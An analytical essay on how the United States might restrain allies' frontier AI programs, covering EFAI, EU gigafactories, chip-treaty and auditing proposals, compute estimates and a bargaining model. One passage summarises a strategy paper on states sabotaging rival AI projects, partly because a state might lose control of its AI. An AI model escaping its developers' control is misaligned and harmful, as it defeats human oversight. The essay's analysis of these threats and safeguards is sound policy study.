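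Chinese open-weight models are another way for allies to guard against a cut-off, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy that a user already has. They are cheap and only some months behind the best American models. Singapore, a close American partner, has built its national AI program on one of them, Alibaba's Qwen. Reiners worries that European users may find them irresistible at a time when European governments have become more cautious about Chinese technology.

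### What the allies are building

Most allied AI programs are older than the cut-off. Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded projects in some 46 countries as of 2026. South Korea's government chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model, and Japan has subsidized computing power for its own developers since 2024. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model" around the time of the June letter, so they had probably been working on the idea for some time. As with the American conditions on launching satellites in the 1970s, the cut-off seems to have given people who already wanted an independent program a better argument for one.

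The largest new joint project came six months later, on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It will combine public computing power with private money to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected opening in the second quarter of 2027. It describes the aim as relying less on American and Chinese suppliers. The private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), or an average of €160 million a year.

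The laboratory is to be non-profit and open, and to study new designs for AI systems, such as models of the physical world, instead of building another chatbot. It will have 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French press report. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night all year. xAI's data center had about nine times as many chips in late 2024.

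EFAI could therefore run serious experiments, but it could not match the American leaders by training ever larger models of the present kind. Its founders seem to have accepted this and are pursuing a new design, which is one of the few ways a smaller laboratory could get ahead. This is close to what Helberg recommends. His criticism of forty national copies doesn't really apply to the seven countries, because they are pooling their money to invent something. But the research may produce nothing useful for years, and Europe's banks and factories will need models in the meantime.

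Mistral is the main European supplier that could provide them. It plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and to raise more capital. Investors valued it at €21 billion in September, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. That gap affects how many chips each company can buy and how many researchers it can hire, but it reflects investors' hopes more than the quality of the models.

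The Commission is also trying to provide more computing power. In July 2026 it invited bids to build at least seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centers for AI. Up to €10 billion of public money is supposed to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. If seven centers shared the full €30 billion equally, each would get about €4.3 billion. This is much more than EFAI's sum, but two-thirds of it would have to come from private investors, who will want paying customers.

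Under an agreement with the European Union, Canadian researchers and start-ups gained access in the autumn to Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, and to the other supercomputers the EU funds. Even together, Canada and Europe remain far behind the giant American data centers (Loupia, 2026, *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*). The agreement also spreads Canada's dependence between two partners, which may be worthwhile even if neither makes it independent.

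Large European companies are mostly betting on using AI. At the Paris summit where EFAI began, eight of them, including Airbus, BMW and Mistral, promised to work together on AI projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026). That forecast comes from people with something to promote. Mistral's presence suggests how building and using AI might support each other. A European developer needs large customers, and those customers would have a supplier that Washington could not order to switch off a model, though it could still restrict the American chips the model runs on.

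## Which levers would work on an ally's frontier AI program

The United States has not yet asked an ally to stop training frontier AI. It might if it believed that an ally's model would help hackers, be stolen by Chinese spies, or take customers from American companies. Guarantees, denial, intelligence and threats have each worked on at least one ally since 1945, but some suit AI better than others.

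Cost will stop most allies' frontier AI programs before Washington has to. CFG, a Brussels think tank, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training frontier models will require a billion-dollar budget from 2027. A French plan called Prométhée, published eight days after the June controls ended, would need €620 billion over three years, or about 7 percent of French national output each year, according to *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (Claret-Trentelivres, Doan, Roucher and colleagues, 2026). Its backers call the plan entirely realistic and hope to raise the money from French savers and foreign investors.

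A patron doesn't need to press an ally to give up a program that would cost the ally more than it gained, because the ally's B in the bargaining condition is already negative. The levers matter for an ally that can afford to try for the frontier, would settle for a less advanced system, or hopes to find a cheaper method.

### Access instead of ownership

West Germany gave up its nuclear option partly because NATO offered it a seat in nuclear planning and American warheads that its own forces trained to deliver. The nearest equivalent in AI is a firm promise of access to American models, which the European Union asked for in June 2026 and did not get.

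Such a promise of AI access has an advantage over a nuclear guarantee because an ally can see whether it is being kept. A German bank can check every day that its AI service still works, but West Germany had no way to test whether the United States would fight a nuclear war for it, short of such a war. Years of uninterrupted service would build trust in a way that speeches can't. Selling access also earns the United States money, whereas keeping divisions in Germany cost it dollars and gold.

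A patron will find it hard to reassure an ally that fears the patron itself. American soldiers on German soil did much to ease West Germans' fear of the Soviet Union. But an ally that wants its own model because Washington might cut it off would get little comfort from a larger American supply. Withdrawing an army division also takes months and happens in full view, while the June letter took effect within hours. In a report from the same month, the European Commission warned that dependence on the big cloud and AI providers would "carry risks to service continuity" (quoted in McNeil (2026), *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*).

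A closer match to the two-key system would be a copy of the model's weights in a guarded data center in the ally's own country, which the ally could run if the American service stopped. But the United States could not take back the copy as it could its warheads, and thieves might steal it. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no AI company then met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs. The copy would go out of date within a year or so, however, so Washington would keep a good deal of control by choosing whether to send the next one.

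### Belfield's allied project

Belfield proposes that allies own part of the work through a partnership of the American government, allied governments and the leading companies. The partnership would build very large computer clusters and train frontier models on them. He bases the idea on the F-35 fighter program, which the United States led and allies joined at one of three levels. An ally's level reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how early it got its aircraft.

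He ranks this partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race with rivals, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. Its ranks add up to 10, compared with 16 for each of the others, and a lower total is better. But this total gives feasibility the same weight as the other criteria, even though the project has to start before it can provide any of the other six benefits.

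Allies would bring money, chipmaking machines, researchers and cheap electricity. Belfield thinks this also gives them some leverage. If Washington shut them out, they could in principle combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity in a project of their own. He calls this very much a second-best choice, and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American protection for it.

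Washington held back important parts of earlier joint projects, and it might do the same with AI. It invited Europe to help develop the space shuttle, then withdrew the most interesting parts of the offer. It gave Japan data on the F-16 for the FS-X fighter but kept the flight-control code. In an AI project, the weights and training methods would be the parts to withhold, and a partner that could only use the finished model would have paid for something it could have rented. Japanese engineers were still satisfied with the FS-X because they got to design a fighter. A joint AI project could similarly replace a national one if allied researchers did some of the central work and their governments kept copies of the result.

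It is less clear why American companies would agree. Belfield expected training to become too expensive for almost every company to afford alone, which would have made allied governments useful as funding partners. But private investors have so far kept funding it, and they don't ask for a share of the model weights.

### A treaty on chips

Belfield's other proposal is a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that followed common safety and security rules, and an international agency would check that they did. A state that broke the rules could buy chips again once it complied. He takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that accept inspections.

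Members would begin with a registry that gave each chip an identity number. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. Members would then add random audits, followed by security features built into the chips, and would refuse to sell to outsiders only as the last step. This is more practical than it sounds because it involves few chips and few sellers. Belfield and others estimate that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to count. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 makers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

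Belfield's proposed treaty would be nearly useless for stopping an ally's program, since an ally that followed the rules could buy as many chips as it liked. It would be more useful for limiting one. All countries would face the same rules, so the treaty would avoid the published ranking of countries that caused so much protest over the AI Diffusion Rule. Belfield concedes that critics might still accuse it of dividing the world into haves and have-nots, as they accuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty reserved nuclear weapons for states that had tested one by a certain date, while any state could qualify for chips under Belfield's treaty.

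The sellers are a bigger problem. They are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and some of these governments are paying for national models themselves. In 1975 France lost little by giving up a plant meant for South Korea, but South Korea is not going to help cut off its own supply of memory chips. Washington would also have to let an international agency judge American developers, which Congress would surely resist. The process would be slow, too. By Belfield's account, the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a standard inspection agreement.

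### What the European laboratory could train

The force of a chip cut-off depends on how much computing power an ally already has. For example, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the laboratory that seven countries launched in December 2026, has an allotment of 100 million graphics-processor hours a year, according to a press report in Le Fil IA. Paperjam's *IA* notes that the seven states have yet to settle what each will contribute, so the figure could change.

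An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they manage 40 percent of this, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then:

**100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year**

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders estimate it. Belfield gives 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ is possible by 2030, which would mean growth of about 3.7 times a year. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, close to this trend. Extending the trend to the end of 2026 gives roughly 3 × 10²⁷.

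| Computing work | Operations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one training run (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| EFAI, a full year | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4, one training run (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| One EU gigafactory, a full year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Frontier training run on trend, end of 2026 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Possible frontier training run, 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ |

EFAI could train seven models of GPT-4's size every year. It would need more than three years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and about twenty to complete a frontier run of the size projected for 2026. Newer chips might cut those times by half or more, but the laboratory would still be far behind.

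The European Union's planned gigafactories would make more difference. McNeil reports that each should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, so at the same speed seven of them could complete a 2026 frontier run in about four months. But the gigafactories don't exist yet. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion had been committed when bidding opened in July, and that the chips would still be American.

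### How fast a cut-off would bite

Unlike reactor fuel, which runs out, chips keep working after the seller stops delivering them. An ally that lost its supply would still fall behind, because everyone else would keep buying. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within months or a few years. If frontier runs grow by a factor of 3.7 each year, the position of an ally with a fixed stock of chips halves relative to the frontier about every six months.

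An ally with one gigafactory running at the end of 2026 could complete about 45 percent of a frontier run's work in a year. One year after a cut-off, it could complete 12 percent of a frontier run of that date, and after two years 3 percent. Without the cut-off, its share would still have fallen, to 24 percent after one year and 13 percent after two if it had planned to double its chips every year. The cut-off therefore leaves it with half the share it would otherwise have had after one year, and a quarter after two.

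If the growth continues, denial would thus end a serious attempt to keep up with the frontier within a year or two. Belfield admits that his proposals would make much less sense if the growth stopped, or if developers learned to train with far fewer chips or to spread a run over many sites. Denial would do less harm to an ally that only wanted to run existing models, because its hospitals and ministries could keep using their machines until they wore out. It would hardly affect EFAI at first. EFAI will use public supercomputers, and if its allotment stays the same, its share will fall from a twentieth of the computing power of a frontier run to about a seventieth within a year, even if Washington sells Europe everything it wants.

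A cut-off could work much faster if the chips enforced it. Belfield describes a small extra processor that would slow or stop the chip unless another party regularly renewed a digital certificate. An ally would then depend on renewals much as a reactor depends on new fuel. He means this as a safeguard against smuggling, but allies would see it as a kill switch, and few would build a national program on chips that contained one. Another version would allow a training run to start only after several governments had approved it, which could give allies a veto over American runs as well.

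An ally that builds more computing capacity also has more to lose. In September 2026, a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager called for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). Mistral, the French developer, plans up to 1 gigawatt of data centers by the same year (Mistral, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*). Unless European companies learn to design competitive AI chips, meeting these targets would leave Europe with much more equipment that only American suppliers could replace.

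### Chinese models as a second source

China helped Pakistan with its bomb design, and it already offers American allies a free substitute for American AI in the form of open-weight models. In August 2026 Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, announced that it would sell access to other developers' open-weight models on its own servers, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Models like this weaken American pressure. An ally loses less if Washington cuts off American models and gains less from a promise of access. But they also reduce B, because a government that mainly wants a model nobody can switch off can adapt a Chinese one for a small fraction of the cost of training its own, and may never start a program. Washington would then have one fewer allied competitor but one more country relying on Chinese AI, which it would probably consider worse.

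Allies can't rely on this supply forever. Chinese developers could stop publishing their best weights, and buyers would struggle to find a fault deliberately hidden in a model. Open weights also wouldn't protect Europe from a chip cut-off, because it would run them largely on American chips.

### What intelligence would reveal

American scientists visited Dimona eight times without finding the plant beneath it. A frontier data center would be much harder to hide. Belfield expects the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Even a gigafactory with 100,000 such chips would draw about 140 megawatts, including cooling. A site like that needs planning permission, a connection to the power grid and a very large order of chips from Nvidia, whose records American officials can ask to see.

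Washington may be able to find an ally's frontier AI program just by reading the news. The Élysée, the French president's office, announced EFAI in a press release, and most governments want publicity for their national programs. For any large program, the chance q that the patron finds it in time is close to 1.

A laboratory of EFAI's size is less conspicuous. Its computing capacity, equivalent to 11,400 chips, draws about 16 megawatts, spread among supercomputers that scientists also use for other work. EFAI's purpose is to look for new designs, and its most important results might not affect its power use at all. A grid operator's records would not show, for example, that it had found a training method that needed a tenth of the usual operations.

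A change of purpose is nearly as hard to detect. The chips that run a chatbot for customers can also train its successor, just as the French atomic energy agency could have used the same computer for power stations or hydrogen bombs. Belfield mentions a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is doing. This protects trade secrets, but the auditor still can't tell whether the chip is training a model or serving customers.

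Washington would learn more from insiders about an ally's AI program than it did about Taiwan's nuclear program. The institute's deputy director told it what Taiwan's hot cells were for, and AI researchers move between companies and talk to each other far more than weapons designers do. But it is hard to say what Washington could do with the information, because it can't take an idea away from an ally's engineers as it took Taiwan's plutonium.

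### Threats and what they cost

Threats to withhold loans and fuel worked better on South Korea and Taiwan than threats to the alliance, and the same should be true of AI. No ally would believe that the United States would leave NATO over a language model, but it would believe a threat to cut off one laboratory's chip supply. At about $30,000 each, 11,400 chips cost roughly $340 million, which is a small fraction of Nvidia's revenue.

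Larger threats are less believable because carrying them out would hurt the United States more. Cutting off all of Europe would destroy much of the American cloud and software business there and make customers elsewhere look for other suppliers. President Johnson had the same problem with threatening to withdraw American troops from Germany.

The European Union could also retaliate. Its anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since the end of 2023, lets it respond to economic pressure on any member with tariffs or limits on access to its market. The EU is also home to ASML, whose chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, publicly supports Mistral's plan to build computing capacity in Europe. But ASML's chipmaking machines, like Nvidia's chips, keep working after deliveries stop, so an embargo would take a year or more to hurt American chip supplies, while harming ASML immediately.

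A bloc can also lose members. EFAI has seven, and their contributions are not yet settled. Washington could offer Poland, which depends heavily on American troops, a better deal on chips for staying out. As with other programs, Washington would have to offer the least before anyone has spent much money.

Doubt about American promises would weaken all of these threats. An ally that gives up its program will depend on American models for as long as they are the best, so it has to trust Washington not to cut off its access anyway or make further demands. The June letter and the repeated demands on the Dutch make that hard.

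### Sabotage between allies

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a much harsher kind of pressure, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or, in the extreme case, by bombing the data center. They have reason to act because the state might lose control of its AI, or keep control and use it against them. The expectation of sabotage deters each state from making such a bid.

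The three think AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they recommend making clear in advance what would provoke which response, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside those data centers.

France and South Korea don't fit easily into this scheme. It uses sabotage to deter rival powers, and its limits on chip access are aimed at terrorists and small pariah states.

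The United States could probably sabotage an ally's program more easily than a rival's, because the ally uses American chips and cloud software. But it would have less reason to, since refusing an export license achieves much the same result and Washington can reverse the refusal the next day. Sabotage also deters only if the target expects it, and openly threatening to attack a NATO member's data center would damage the alliance more than any model could. If Washington acted secretly and the ally found out, every government that had bought American technology would wonder whether its own systems were compromised. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but it responded to France's program by refusing to sell France a computer.

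The scheme might even make American protection more valuable. If an allied project looked like a bid for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), China or Russia might try to sabotage it, and the ally would want American help to defend its data centers.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, because both need scarce and expensive equipment that inspectors can count. The comparison is good for the equipment but much weaker for what the equipment produces.

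Most of the nuclear bargains worked because a country can have nuclear power without a bomb. South Korea, for example, kept its reactors and gave up reprocessing. With frontier AI, the same model that repairs one bank's software can also find the flaws in another's. A developer can add filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but an ally has no separate dangerous part to surrender. If it ends its program, it also gives up the civilian product, which voters and companies will miss far more than they would miss a bomb.

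Governments ran the nuclear programs, while companies build most frontier models. This can help the patron, since TSMC and G42 gave in to pressure faster than most governments do. But it also means that an allied government may be unable to deliver what it promises. A government can close a state laboratory more easily than it can forbid a private company to train a model or stop the company's researchers from starting again abroad.

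There is no agreement on what an ally would have to stop doing. Everyone can recognize a nuclear test, and South Korea's missile limit was set in kilometers. The obvious equivalent for AI is a limit on the number of operations in a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, more than anyone had used at the time. EFAI could exceed that threshold with its first year's allotment and still be far behind the leaders.

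To hold an ally at a tenth of the frontier, a limit on operations would have to grow by a factor of about 3.7 every year, whereas Washington and Seoul changed the missile limit four times in 42 years. A fixed limit would fall further behind the frontier, but it would still allow more capable systems over time, because better methods get more out of the same number of operations.

The speed of AI progress also shortens how long an ally's success lasts. Once Israel and Pakistan had the bomb, the United States could do little except ask them to keep quiet about it, because a bomb stays dangerous for decades. A two-year-old AI model is of little interest, so an ally that reaches the frontier has to keep buying chips to stay there, and the patron can still withhold them. But diplomacy is slow compared with AI progress. Fourteen months passed between Washington's first firm evidence of South Korea's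 plans and the cancellation of the French plant. On the recent trend, frontier training runs would grow more than fourfold in that time.

### Two hypothetical allies

Suppose Washington asks two allies to stop training their own frontier models. One is a small country that imports all its chips and hosts American troops. The other is a large bloc with a rich market, several AI developers and a company like ASML. Allowing for doubt about the patron's promises, each ally stops if B < q × r × L + G − s × L. The numbers in this example are invented.

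| | Small importer | Large bloc |
|---|---|---|
| B, net value of the program | 15 | 60 |
| q, chance of discovery | 1 | 1 |
| r, chance that the patron carries out its threat | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| L, loss if it does | 20 | 150 |
| G, value of the offer for stopping | 8 | 20 |
| s, chance of suffering the loss anyway | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right-hand side | 18 | 27.5 |
| Decision | Stops | Continues |

The small country's program is worth only 15 because an adapted Chinese model can meet most of its needs. Washington threatens to refuse chips for its data centers, which would cost American companies little, so r is high. It also offers guaranteed access to American models and a small part in a joint project if the country stops. The total is 0.6 × 20 + 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 18, which is more than 15, so the country stops. This result depends heavily on trust. If another episode like that of June 2026 raised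 s to 0.3, the total would fall to 14 and the country would continue its program.

The bloc values its program at 60, partly as insurance against Washington. It has far more to lose, but it can retaliate, so it doubts that Washington would act (r = 0.15). The total is 0.15 × 150 + 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 27.5, less than half of what the program is worth to the bloc. To change the decision, Washington would have to raise r above about 0.37 by convincing the bloc that it was ready for a trade war.

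Washington could ask the bloc for less. Suppose it wanted only early safety tests of new models, better protection of their weights and no sales to the Chinese military, and the bloc valued its loss from these conditions at 10. The offer of 20 would outweigh that loss even if the threat gave the bloc no reason to agree, because it thought it was just as likely to lose its supplies after agreeing as after refusing. Europe made a similar choice in 2004, when it kept Galileo but moved its signal.
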